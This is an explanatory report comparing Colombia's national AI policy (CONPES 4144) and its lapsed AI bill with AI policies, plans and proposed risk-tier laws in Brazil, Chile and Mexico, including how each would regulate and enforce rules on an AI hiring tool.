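# Colombia's AI policy compared with those of Brazil, Chile and Mexico

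## What each country has adopted

A national artificial intelligence (AI) policy sets out what a government wants from AI and which public bodies should act on it. It usually covers research, skills, data, computing and possible harms, and it is usually not a law. All four countries have something of this kind, in quite different forms. Colombia has a national policy that runs to 2030, and Chile has one that runs to 2031. Brazil has an investment plan and a general AI bill, PL 2338, which its Senate passed in December 2024. Mexico has a declaration of principles, several competing bills and, since April 2026, a national plan without legal force.

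The governments that adopted the Colombian and Chilean policies left office in 2026, so the legal form of each text matters more now than when it was adopted.

| Document | Date | Issuing body | Legal form | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONPES 4144 (Colombia) | 14 February 2025 | National Council for Economic and Social Policy | Policy document, not a statute | 2030 |
| National AI Policy, 2024 update (Chile) | Signed 11 April 2024, published 28 January 2025 | Science ministry | Decree 12 | 2031 |
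| Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA) | First version July 2024, final text June 2025 | Science ministry (MCTI) | Investment plan | 2024 to 2028 |
| Chapultepec Principles (Mexico) | 29 January 2026 | Science ministry (Secihti) and digital agency (ATDT) | Non-binding declaration | None |
| National AI Plan (Mexico) | April 2026 | Digital agency (ATDT) | Government plan, neither law nor decree | 2026 |

### What a CONPES document can bind

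Colombia's National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) brings together the president and the cabinet. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts the council's papers with the relevant ministries, and each approved paper is titled CONPES followed by a number. A CONPES document on a policy of this size has a diagnosis and an action plan that lists a responsible body, a deadline and an estimated cost for each action. The DNP then monitors progress.

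CONPES 4144 carries weight inside the executive because ministers approved its actions in council, under their own president, and the DNP can show which of them is late. It has little weight outside the executive, and its operative chapter is titled "Recomendaciones" (recommendations). The council cannot use a CONPES document to prohibit a use of AI, fine a company or change a statute. The document estimates costs, but the money still has to come through the annual budget, which Congress votes on. A later government can let the actions lapse, or approve a new document in their place, without asking Congress.

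### From CONPES 3975 to CONPES 4144

Colombia's first AI policy, CONPES 3975 of 2019, also covered digital transformation in general. CONPES 4144, the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), credited the 2019 policy with progress on the basic conditions for adopting digital technology, but judged that the country still had little capacity to research, develop or adopt AI.

Between the two came a document from a single ministry. On 12 February 2024 the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, MinCiencias, presented a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. Its staff built it with a method for "mission-oriented" innovation policy, in which officials first agree on a challenge and a mission with outside participants and then work back to the steps needed. They drew on CONPES 3975, an existing Colombian ethical framework for AI, and recommendations from UNESCO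 and the OECD, among other things. The result has five areas:

- ethics and governance
- education, research and innovation
- data and organisations
- innovative and emerging industries
- privacy, cybersecurity and defence

Each area has its own routes in the roadmap's action plan, and MinCiencias also rated the innovation work in each by technological maturity. The ministry looked to national and local governments for a regulatory framework, money and a "legal and criminal structure" for AI, and to universities for curricula and research projects. Investors would bring private capital, which the ministry listed alongside tax benefits. Indigenous authorities, Black community councils, Roma groups and peasant communities would help to identify problems and monitor programmes, and better data about them was meant to guard against bias.

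CONPES 4144 keeps most of the roadmap's structure but rearranges it. Ethics and governance is again the first heading. Education, research and innovation became two axes, one for research and one for skills. Data is now grouped with computing infrastructure, and the industrial area became a wider axis on adoption by firms, public bodies and regions. Privacy and digital security are now lines of action under risk mitigation. The clearest additions are separate lines on job displacement, intellectual property and physical or mental harm. The roadmap's introduction had mentioned job losses as a concern, but none of its areas was dedicated to them. Criminal law, tax benefits and defence do not appear in the titles of the new policy's lines of action, although the defence ministry is one of the eight bodies on the cover.

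CONPES 4144 has different headings from the roadmap, but the change of author may matter more. The roadmap was a guide from one ministry and did not bind the others. The DNP, six ministries and the president's administrative department wrote CONPES 4144 jointly, and the whole cabinet approved it. It commits them to 106 actions by 2030, at an estimated cost of about 479 billion pesos.

CONPES organised those actions under six axes: ethics and governance; data and infrastructure; research, development and innovation; skills and digital talent; risk mitigation; and use and adoption. The axes match the six headings of the diagnosis, which lists 25 problems, and the action plan has one line of action for each problem. The problems include poor internet access, the shortage of specialists, the weak exchange of data between public bodies and the low use of AI by companies.

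Colombia's plan ties each action to a diagnosed problem, which makes it easy to audit but leaves any problem missing from the diagnosis without an action. The three international rankings tabulated in the diagnosis date from 2022 and 2023, so parts of it were already old when the plan was approved. The 25 remedies also vary in strength. Most of those in the data and infrastructure axis are promises to strengthen or increase something, while several in the risk axis are promises to monitor labour displacement, possible intellectual property violations, and effects on physical and mental health. The plan's general objective is to create capacity for AI to drive social and economic change, and five of the six axes serve that aim more directly than they serve protection.

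### Chile's policy and its update

Chile's science ministry approved a National AI Policy by Decree 20 in September 2021, with a ten-year horizon and three axes. The first covered enabling factors (talent, infrastructure and data), the second development and adoption, and the third ethics, regulation, and social and economic effects.

The update in Ministerio de Ciencia de Chile's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025) keeps the three-axis structure and the 2031 horizon. The ministry mainly revised the third axis, now called governance and ethics, citing AI's rapid development since 2021. More than 300 people took part in a UNESCO readiness exercise in 2023, and 640 joined an online consultation on the third axis in early 2024.

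The resulting policy is more explicit about law than the titles of Colombia's 25 lines. Under "regulation and institutions", the ministry aimed to promote a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI systems. It added ethical and transparency requirements for public purchasing, and minimum requirements on matters such as accountability and data protection. The same axis has headings on international coordination, and on the environment and the climate crisis. The ministry also pointed to Chile's first place in the 2023 Latin American AI Index, though the index comes from CENIA, Chile's own national AI centre.

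Chile's president and science minister adopted the update by Decree 12, which they signed on 11 April 2024 but which appeared in the official gazette only on 28 January 2025. A decree is firmer than a CONPES document in that it is a formal legal act, and a later president would have to issue another decree to revoke it. Decree 12 is no more binding on companies, though, because it consists of principles and objectives, typically worded with verbs such as "promote" and "encourage".

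The decree also has less operational detail than CONPES 4144. The ministry left the individual initiatives to an updated action plan that it would write later. The 177 actions associated with the update therefore probably belong to that plan, and they are a poor comparison for Colombia's 106 actions, which the cabinet approved as part of the policy itself.

### Brazil's plan and the idea of a risk-tier law

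Brazil published an AI strategy in 2021, but the current document is the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, or PBIA, for 2024 to 2028. The science ministry, MCTI, presented a first version in July 2024 and published the final text in June 2025. It has five axes:

1. AI infrastructure and development
2. dissemination, education and training
3. AI for better public services
4. AI for business innovation
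5. support for regulation and governance

The list in Brazil's PBIA overlaps heavily with Colombia's, but the plan has a different purpose. MCTI built it around investments, with some actions intended to have immediate effect and others to build lasting capacity. The plan supports the process of regulation but doesn't set the rules, because those are covered by the bill PL 2338.

PL 2338 is a proposal for a risk-tier law, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, bans the worst uses and puts heavier duties on the riskier of the rest. The usual model is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit, have to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and synthetic media come under lighter transparency rules, and most other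 systems face few or no new duties. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Latin American legislators who follow the model are therefore borrowing its heaviest duties before anyone has seen how they work in practice.

None of the policies or plans in the table could do this job. Duties on private companies, with penalties behind them, need a statute.

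### Mexico's principles, plan and bills

In 2018 Mexico's government, under Enrique Peña Nieto, announced one of the first AI strategies in Latin America. His term ended that December, and the next administration did not continue it.

The next attempt came from outside the executive. In May 2024, the National AI Alliance (ANIA) published a proposed national agenda for 2024 to 2030. Senator Alejandra Lagunes had convened the alliance, a coalition of specialists, companies, academics and civil society groups. The agenda was addressed to the next government and did not become government policy. The alliance also worked with UNESCO (2024) on an assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI, to which more than 250 people contributed.

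The first official text on AI from Mexico's present administration was the declaration known as the Chapultepec Principles. The science ministry, Secihti, and the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications, ATDT, presented it on 29 January 2026 at a forum that, according to Secihti (2026), was meant to open a national dialogue on AI. Secihti's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) contains ten principles. Some are close to rules. A human must answer for every decision made with AI support, and a decision that nobody can explain should not be automated. Officials should assess social, territorial and environmental effects before and during the use of AI in public programmes. Other principles set general aims: AI should expand rights and produce well-being for everyone, people should decide about it collectively, and strategic technology should serve national needs. The rest concern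 education, data as a public good, and cultural diversity, including language collections that would let AI systems draw on Indigenous languages.

Several of these are more specific than any heading in CONPES 4144. Taken literally, the rule on unexplained decisions would keep much of current machine learning out of public administration. But Secihti and ATDT described their adoption as "guiding in nature", and the declaration has no deadlines, assigned tasks or complaints procedure.

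The National AI Plan followed in April. It became widely known only in early September, according to Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Its theme is technological sovereignty, by which the government means less dependence on foreign corporations. Much of it concerns projects, several of them already under way: a public supercomputer called Coatlicue, a free training centre, and an "AI Factory" of 100 experts who develop software for public services. Salazar (2026), in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, found the plan well structured and thought it might become the basis for future regulation, but stressed that it is neither a law nor a presidential decree and contains no mechanisms for implementation. A CONPES document is not a law either, but it does specify what each ministry must do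 and by when.

Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to a national strategy. In late September, specialists quoted in ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA* (2026) warned that Mexico still lacked a national vision of the role it wanted to play in AI. An October column, Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), welcomed what it called the country's "first" national AI strategy, overlooking the one from 2018, but complained that it came late and didn't set dates for everything it promised.

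El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reports that Mexico scored 35 out of 100 for policy capacity in a comparison of ten middle-income countries by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research centre. This was the lowest score of the ten, and Brazil scored 88. Policy capacity here measures whether a government has a political vision for AI and enough commitment to it. The data predate Mexico's April plan, which was supposed to fill that gap.

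Mexico still had no general AI law in early December 2026, and one looked further off than it had in the spring. The Senate's special committee said on 21 April that it was ready to present a bill, but the session ended without a text reaching the floor, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026). In September, ABC Color still described Congress as moving towards a law by the end of the year. On 3 December, President Claudia Sheinbaum called regulation indispensable and announced another round of consultation, through forums with specialists and legislators that will begin in 2027, according to López Martínez (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*. The forums are meant to set rules for the development and use of AI, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México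 durante 2027* (2026).

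## How each country treats risk, in policy and in proposed law

Colombia's AI policy, CONPES 4144, addresses risk by assigning public bodies studies, guidelines and strategies to produce. The bills that followed it would instead put duties on whoever builds or uses an AI system. The example of a company that buys an AI tool to screen job applicants shows this difference in Colombia and the other three countries.

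### The risk axis of CONPES 4144

The risk-mitigation axis has 21 actions, most of which result in a document. The ministry of information technologies, MinTIC, must update the state's information security model and its guidelines for reporting AI security incidents. Each public body then monitors its own incidents. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection law, must produce a comparative study of that law and, each year from 2026 to 2030, a report on harm to privacy. Other bodies must review research on mental health, write guidelines on energy use, and run a campaign about the use of deepfakes in gender-based violence.

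CONPES scheduled the guidelines on safe and responsible use by public bodies for 2027 to 2030, and the campaign on AI-generated false information for 2028 to 2030.

None of the 21 actions sorts AI systems by risk, so the axis does not distinguish a tool that rejects job applicants from a spam filter. The closest actions are the labour ministry's study of how digital change affects occupations and its strategy to protect workers from automation. Neither covers applicants rejected by an AI tool. An employer's current duties when using such a tool come from data protection law. In August 2024 the SIC issued a circular on personal data in AI systems, which calls for a privacy impact study where the processing is likely to put people at high risk.

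### Colombia's government bill of 2025

The government of Gustavo Petro first tried to fill this gap with a bill on 7 May 2025. MinTIC's *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025) summarised the bill as having four risk categories: prohibited, for systems that threaten human rights, then high, limited and low. On 28 July three ministers and a large group of legislators filed another bill, numbered 043 in the Senate and 324 in the Chamber.

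Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025) sets out the second bill as filed, beside the changes proposed for its first debate. It has four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Subliminal manipulation that causes grave harm; general social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification in public places without a judge's order | No general use; exceptions for research and technical pilots under independent ethical supervision |
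| High risk | Hiring, access to education, public benefits, critical infrastructure, justice | Risk management, transparency, human oversight and an impact assessment |
| Specific transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Users must know that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The science ministry (MinCiencias) published a public guide, *ABC del Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), which described critical systems, the top risk tier, as subject to prior review but not banned in advance. Article 5 is stricter and prohibits some systems, such as those for subliminal manipulation, unless an exception applies.

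The high-risk tier was less settled than it appears in the table. The bill named areas of use as a reference, but the science ministry would have drawn up the list after public consultation and would have had 24 months to write the technical rules. Hiring would probably have been on the list, because the reference areas included tools that select staff, rate performance or help decide promotions and dismissals.

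Article 6 would have required the employer, as the "implementer" of the screening tool, to assess the tool's impact before using it. The assessment would have had to cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and risk of discrimination, the quality and representativeness of its data, and the arrangements for explanation and human oversight. The employer would have had to repeat the assessment after any substantial change and review it at least once a year. If the tool displaced the company's recruiters, another article would have required a plan to relocate or train them.

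The bill allowed penalties as severe as fines and the suspension or closure of a system, but gave priority to guidance and correction. The December 2025 draft removed an article that would have given the government a year to propose new AI offences for the criminal code.

### How the bill died, and what replaced it

In September 2025, Petro's government asked Congress to treat the AI bill as urgent, which is supposed to produce a decision within 30 days in each chamber. The report for the first debate was ready by 3 December. According to Lozano's *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* (2026), the debate never took place, and the bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote.

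The delay caused the bill to lapse because it had not yet passed a debate. An ordinary bill carries over into the next legislative year only if it has passed at least one, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC No. 16* (2026). A lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) said Congress would need a new text and a full set of new debates to take up the proposal again.

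The bill died even though it had received detailed comments. Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a forum that two Colombian universities have run since 2023, sent Congress article-by-article proposals in March. More than 500 people had taken part in its twelve sessions, including officials, academics, and company and union representatives. The forum also counted 28 pending bills that dealt significantly with AI, which suggests how scattered the legislative effort had become.

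The technology industry's trade association wanted the bill archived. According to Lozano, it argued that small and medium-sized firms make up 91.8% of Colombian companies and that only 2.4% of those firms use AI. These figures are evidence that adoption is low, but not that the bill would have kept it low, because most everyday uses would have fallen into the two lower tiers.

The new Congress opened on 20 July 2026, and its members soon filed replacement bills. According to another lawyer in Semana, Bill 025 of 2026, in the Chamber, repeats much of the archived text, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. An employer with a screening tool would therefore probably have roughly the same duties under it. A third lawyer thought the government of Abelardo de la Espriella, Petro's successor, would probably not back the bill as it stood.

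In the Senate, John Amaya of the Green Alliance filed bill 065, which would regulate AI "comprehensively", from research to sale and use. Its principles include transparency, human oversight and data protection. These suggest some duties for the employer, but human oversight could mean anything from a signature at the end of the process to fully rereading every rejected application.

Besides Amaya's bill, Universidad Externado de Colombia lists Senate bill 138, a general framework for promoting AI and using it responsibly, and bill 125, on AI and the right to work. Lozano complained in October that neither of the two new bills he knew of dealt with who loses their job, but job stability is one of bill 125's aims. The bill's backers may have an outdated view of AI. In its case for a bill on AI and work, Centro Democrático (2026), the party of one of bill 125's sponsors, described progress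 in AI as limited so far to very specific tasks, which was no longer true in 2026.

In early August, all of these bills were at the start of the legislative process. A new cross-party commission on digital policy hopes to build a common position in Congress. It favours rules proportionate to risk but opposes adopting foreign regulatory models automatically, so some version of the risk tiers could survive under a government that dislikes the old bill.

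### Brazil's PL 2338

Brazil has gone further than Colombia. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338 in 2023, and the Senate passed a substitute text by the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists only four senators as voting against it. The Senate shelved seven competing bills the same day and sent PL 2338 to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

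Press summaries give different numbers of risk tiers because the text names only two categories, "excessive" risk and high risk, and leaves all other systems unlabelled. Counting those other systems as a tier makes three. General-purpose models have a separate test for "systemic" risk, which can add to the count.

Excessive-risk uses are banned. They include:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause harm
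- predicting from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime
- producing child sexual abuse material
- illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities
- autonomous weapons
- live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people and fugitives, among others

The exceptions for biometric identification are broad enough that police could still make considerable use of it.

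The high-risk list in Brazil's bill covers recruitment, access to education and essential services, critical infrastructure, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, justice and border control. Senators removed online platforms' recommendation systems from the list shortly before the vote. The developer of a high-risk system or the organisation that deploys it, depending on their role, must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the conclusions without trade secrets.

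Brazil's PL 2338 differs most from Colombia's archived bill in the rights it gives people. Everyone would have the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and rights to privacy and non-discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review.

An employer in São Paulo would therefore have to tell applicants about the screening tool and be ready to explain a rejection. Someone at the company would need the authority to reverse it. The employer would have to keep records of how the tool operated, test it and take steps against bias, and might share the impact assessment with the developer. A tool that performed only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format, would be exempt from the high-risk duties.

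Developers of general-purpose and generative models would have to assess their expected risks before release. If a model poses systemic risk, they would also have to document tests, describe the risks they couldn't remove and publish a summary of the training data. The copyright chapter goes further than the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they had used, rights holders could refuse to let their works be used, and commercial developers would have to pay for the works they used. Research bodies, libraries and museums would be exempt for non-commercial work.

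A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Regulators could also suspend the AI system.

The Chamber put off its vote on PL 2338 in 2026, so the Senate's text is still a proposal. When the year began, technology companies and artists still disagreed about payment for training data, and the sections on regulators still had a constitutional weakness, because only the president can propose laws that give new functions to executive bodies. The government had sent Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to fix that weakness. The general election in October 2026 probably also made a contested vote harder to schedule.

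### Chile's bill and the plan to drop its categories

Gabriel Boric's government sent Chile's AI bill, Boletín 16821-19, to Congress in May 2024. It set four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The first covered uses such as subliminal manipulation, social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images. High-risk systems would need risk management, data governance, technical documentation, activity records and human oversight. Companies would classify their own systems without prior approval and could be fined for breaking the rules.

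The bill left the detailed list of high-risk uses to a later regulation. Employers could guess that recruitment would be on the list, as in Europe, but couldn't be sure. If it was, an employer using an AI recruitment tool would need human supervision of the tool and enough documentation from the supplier to show how it worked.

The government of José Antonio Kast, who took office in March 2026, planned to replace this scheme with a framework without risk categories. The employer would then no longer have to classify the screening tool by risk or take on duties based on its category. Other laws would still apply, including Chile's new data protection statute, which Congress passed in 2024 with a start date of 1 December 2026. It lets people object to automated decisions that significantly affect them and ask for human intervention, so an applicant could use it after a rejection. This protects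 applicants less than an assessment beforehand would, because each applicant has to find out about the tool and complain.

### Mexico's bills and the power to pass a general law

Mexican legislators have proposed both approaches. In 2023 Ignacio Loyola, a deputy from the conservative National Action Party, proposed a law on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics. It relied on a national ethics council and on official standards to be set later. In 2024 Ricardo Monreal, then a senator for the governing party, Morena, proposed a federal law that sorted AI systems by risk and put the telecommunications regulator in charge. Mexico has since abolished that regulator, so legislators would have to rewrite Monreal's bill to revive it.

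Neither Loyola's bill nor Monreal's became law. Under Loyola's, the employer would have had to wait for the standards. Monreal's was closer to the European model, which classifies recruitment as a high-risk use.

The constitution is another obstacle. Mexico's Congress has only the powers the constitution gives it, mainly in Article 73, and none of them is specific to AI. Congress can regulate AI through subjects it already controls, such as commerce, telecommunications and labour. But a "general law", which divides responsibilities between the federation, the states and the municipalities, needs a clearer constitutional basis. Monreal and others have proposed amending Article 73 to provide one. Two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and a majority of the state legislatures must approve an amendment.

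Mexico's Congress may not need to wait to regulate AI in hiring, because it already legislates on labour and could add a rule on screening tools to the federal labour law. The country's 2025 data protection law lets people object when automated processing significantly affects them and evaluates matters such as their performance at work without human involvement. The Chapultepec Principles' rule on human responsibility goes further but doesn't bind employers.

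### Do risk tiers suit a small economy?

Supporters of risk tiers argue that rules should be proportionate to risk. The explanatory report for Colombia's bill presented tiers as a way to let low- and medium-risk AI grow without extra burdens while the state concentrates on uses that can do real damage. A law without tiers must impose the same duties on a CV screener and a spelling checker, or impose very little on both. Tiers also let companies know in advance which uses regulators will focus on.

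Critics can reply that these categories provide less certainty than they appear to. In Colombia and Chile, regulators would have written the high-risk list only after the law passed. Categories also become outdated quickly when one general-purpose model can both screen CVs and answer customers. The usual answer is to classify the use rather than the model, as Article 5 of the Colombian bill did. That works for a CV-screening tool, but less well for an assistant that an office uses for everything, because nobody may notice when staff start using it to rank applicants.

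The argument against risk tiers in small economies is mainly about the cost of compliance. A firm with 20 employees can't pay for the lawyers and auditors that a large bank can. Foreign suppliers might also decide that a small market isn't worth the paperwork. The Colombian bill partly addressed these concerns by exempting every system outside the high-risk tier from the impact assessment. A bakery with a chatbot, for example, would only have had to tell customers that they were talking to a chatbot.

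The reply fails for a small firm that buys a hiring tool. Article 6 made the implementer responsible for the assessment, which included analysing the quality and representativeness of data that only the supplier may have seen. PL 2338 handles this better because it ties the duty to each company's role in the supply chain. Colombia's legislators could do the same in bill 025 by requiring the supplier to document the data and test for bias, and the employer to check how the tool performs on its own applicants and have a person review rejections. That would address much of the industry's objection while keeping the risk tiers.

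Low adoption can be an argument for or against a law. If very few small firms use AI, few would bear the cost of a law today, but a costly law could also deter firms that have yet to start. Nobody has good evidence of how large this deterrent effect is in Latin America, and evidence from Europe won't be available until its postponed high-risk duties apply.

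## Who coordinates and who would enforce

All four countries have someone to write AI policy. Brazil and Chile also have a coordinator to get ministries to carry it out, Colombia has one on paper, and Mexico has one for digital government but not for AI as a whole. None has an AI regulator, because none has a general AI law. A regulator would check, for example, whether an employer had met a duty to assess a hiring tool. Data protection authorities cover part of the gap.

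| Country | Writes the policy | Coordinates ministries | Enforces rules, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | DNP with the ministries | The Presidency's office, under a model due in 2025 | SIC, for personal data only |
| Brazil | MCTI | Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation | ANPD, for personal data only |
| Chile | Science ministry | Science ministry, with 14 ministries in the follow-up | New data protection agency, due to start on 1 December |
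| Mexico | ATDT and Secihti | ATDT, for federal digital services | Anti-corruption ministry, for personal data only |

### How CONPES 4144 divides the work

In Colombia the Presidency's administrative department is supposed to coordinate the policy, but the cabinet approved the whole plan before anyone had decided how coordination would work. CONPES gave the department until the end of 2025 to define a "governance model" with the DNP, MinTIC and MinCiencias, put it into practice and then formalise it in a legal instrument. The model had to set out how public bodies would work together, how the regions would take part, and how to evaluate the policy's effect on fundamental rights.

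The two technology ministries, MinTIC and MinCiencias, are to carry out much of the policy. The closing recommendations list eleven tasks for MinTIC, including a national computing strategy, regional data centres, standards for exchanging data and public training programmes. They list six for MinCiencias, which was to create a national advisory council of AI experts in 2025, find a way to speed up very large data centres, and propose that AI projects get priority for research tax benefits.

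The division of responsibilities is untidy. Both ministries work on data centres, while the Presidency has its own strategy for AI infrastructure in the public sector. Work on ethics is also split between the Presidency, which was to produce rules or guidelines for national public bodies, and MinCiencias, which was to produce recommendations for private organisations. The DNP will work out how to involve local governments only between 2028 and 2030.

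The DNP's main job is monitoring. Every six months, each responsible body reports what it has done and spent, and the DNP has to consolidate and publish the results. The first report was for June 2025 and the last will be for December 2030. The text gives the total as eight reports, but the timetable below it lists twelve, which matches six years of half-yearly reporting.

Three of those dates had passed by 25 August 2026, when the columnist Harold Castilla Devoz complained in Semana's *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026) that there was no public progress report on the policy. He also wrote that the country still had to settle who governs AI, almost eight months after the governance model was due. A column is weaker evidence than an audit, and the ministries may well have reported to the DNP internally. But reports that outsiders can't find put pressure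 on ministries only if the current government cares about the plan, and the government that approved it has left office.

### What Colombia's data protection regulator can do

Under Colombia's 2012 data protection law, the SIC can investigate companies, order them to correct or block data, fine them up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages and suspend their data processing for up to six months. If sensitive data is involved, it can close an operation permanently. In October 2025 it ordered World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises to prove they are human, to close its Colombian operation permanently.

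These powers apply only where personal data is involved. The SIC could act against an employer whose screening tool used applicants' data without a legal basis, but it has no general power to act just because the tool ranks people badly. It also can't fine public bodies. If a ministry breaks the law, the SIC has to refer the case to the Procuraduría, the office that disciplines public officials. That gap is awkward because the national policy promotes AI throughout the public sector. A reform to update the law went to Congress but was archived, Semana reports.

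The AI bill that lapsed in June would have given Colombia a lead authority on AI, the ministry MinCiencias. The ministry would have written the rules for AI, but it would not have been an independent regulator. It also funds and promotes AI, so it would have been under pressure to go easy on the projects it supports, and the president can dismiss its minister at will.

### What has changed since August 2026

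Abelardo de la Espriella became president on 7 August. His most visible step on AI so far came on 18 September, when he named David Vélez, the Colombian co-founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, as his unpaid main adviser on AI. According to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026), the president asked Vélez to help build a "smaller, efficient and modern" state, change education and direct social programmes to the people who need them. Vélez and his team are to present a project that the government would turn into "state policy".

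Radio Santa Fe's account of the announcement does not mention CONPES 4144. The new project could revise that document, replace it or become a separate programme for digitising government. Las2orillas' *Cuál será el cargo de David Vélez, el cerebro de Nubank* (2026) describes the role mainly as digitising government by simplifying procedures, putting services online and promoting AI within the state.

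Vélez has direct access to the president, which the DNP's monitoring staff may not have, and that could improve coordination more than another committee would. But an unpaid adviser can't sign a decree or give orders to a ministry, and he answers only to the president. Las2orillas also reports that he joined the board of OpenAI. The company sells AI to governments, so Colombia would need to keep his advice out of its purchasing decisions.

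A second change, which could matter more, is the fiscal adjustment bill known as the Economic Rescue Law, which the government sent to Congress in late October. It would give the president special powers for six months to reorganise the administration, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno De la Espriella buscaría fusionar los ministerios de Educación y Ciencia* (2026). The plan would cut the number of state bodies from 209 to 104, merge MinCiencias with the education ministry and create two new ministries, according to El Espectador's *Estos serían los ministerios que fusionaría y las entidades que eliminaría* (2026). Realpe Iregui's *Ley de Rescate permitirá fusionar o retirar ministerios, superintendencias y agencias* (2026) reports that the powers would extend to superintendencies, the class of regulator that includes the SIC, though this doesn't mean the government intends to change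 the SIC.

*Así son las propuestas de recorte del Estado* (Espinosa Becerra, 2026) reports that in early November politicians were still arguing over rival plans to cut the state, some of which would eliminate as many as 13 ministries. MinCiencias still existed on 25 November, when *Minciencias quedó moribunda* (De la Torre, 2026) predicted that it would be one of the first bodies to merge.

A merged ministry would presumably inherit MinCiencias's tasks under CONPES 4144, and having research and skills under one minister might even help. The immediate risk is delay, since officials waiting to learn where they will work are unlikely to prioritise an expert council that was due last year. The DNP's report for December 2026 will be the first to cover the new government's work.

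### Brazil

Brazil also has several bodies, but their roles are clearer. MCTI leads the PBIA, and the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation, now governed by Decree 12.308 of 2024, handles coordination. The office of the president's chief of staff chairs the committee. This matters because a science ministry has no authority over other ministries, while the chief of staff's office can bring a dispute to the president.

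Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models, with a daily fine for non-compliance. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how it was using their data and make it easier to object. The ANPD can also audit an automated decision for discrimination if a company cites trade secrecy in refusing to explain it. Like the SIC, it has no general authority over AI systems that don't use personal data.

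Brazil's PL 2338 would set up a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), coordinated by the ANPD, the country's data protection authority. Existing regulators, such as the central bank and the health agency, would apply the AI rules in their own sectors. The ANPD would issue general rules and oversee uses of AI that no other regulator covers. A council would bring the regulators together, and a committee of experts and scientists would advise them. A hiring tool used in São Paulo would probably fall to the ANPD, because no federal agency specialises in recruitment.

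PL 2338 has a constitutional weakness because a senator, not the president, proposed the ANPD's new functions. The Supreme Court has held that the president can't cure such a defect by signing the bill into law, so a company fined under the Senate's text could have argued that the ANPD never validly received the power to fine it. The government's companion bill of December 2025 removes that argument by setting up the SIA on the president's initiative. The Chamber's vote on PL 2338 has been postponed, and the SIA exists only in draft.

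### Chile

In Chile, the science ministry writes and coordinates the AI policy, and 14 ministries take part in the follow-up. One ministry is therefore clearly responsible for the policy, but it is in a weak position because it is young and small and relies on larger ministries to act.

Disputes over Chile's new AI bill in 2026 showed that the science ministry can set the agenda on AI but can't get its way against the finance ministry. In August the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was preparing to replace the whole text of the Boric government's bill, which she called "incongruent", according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that manages the government's bills then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, as Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de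 IA* (2026) reports. By 12 November the finance ministry had rejected a tax break that she wanted for technology companies, according to T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026).

Enforcement in Chile is about to improve. The country has had no specialised data protection authority, so people have mostly had to take complaints to court. A new data protection agency is due to start on 1 December 2026, together with the data protection statute. It can fine companies up to 20,000 monthly tax units, a Chilean unit adjusted for inflation, and more for large companies that reoffend. Boric's bill would also have put the agency in charge of enforcing the AI rules. Under a lighter framework, it might have little to enforce beyond data protection. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the government would have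 to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

### Mexico

The ATDT's powers go beyond its part in a non-binding declaration. It has had the rank of a ministry since January 2025 and can set standards for the digital services and technology purchases of federal bodies. Secihti controls scholarships, research grants and public research centres, and can attach conditions to the funding, but neither body can fine a private employer over a hiring tool.

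They have not used these powers to enforce the Chapultepec Principles, which are voluntary even for public bodies, according to Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026). The ATDT could probably have made at least some of the principles binding on federal ministries without a new law, for instance as conditions for buying an AI system.

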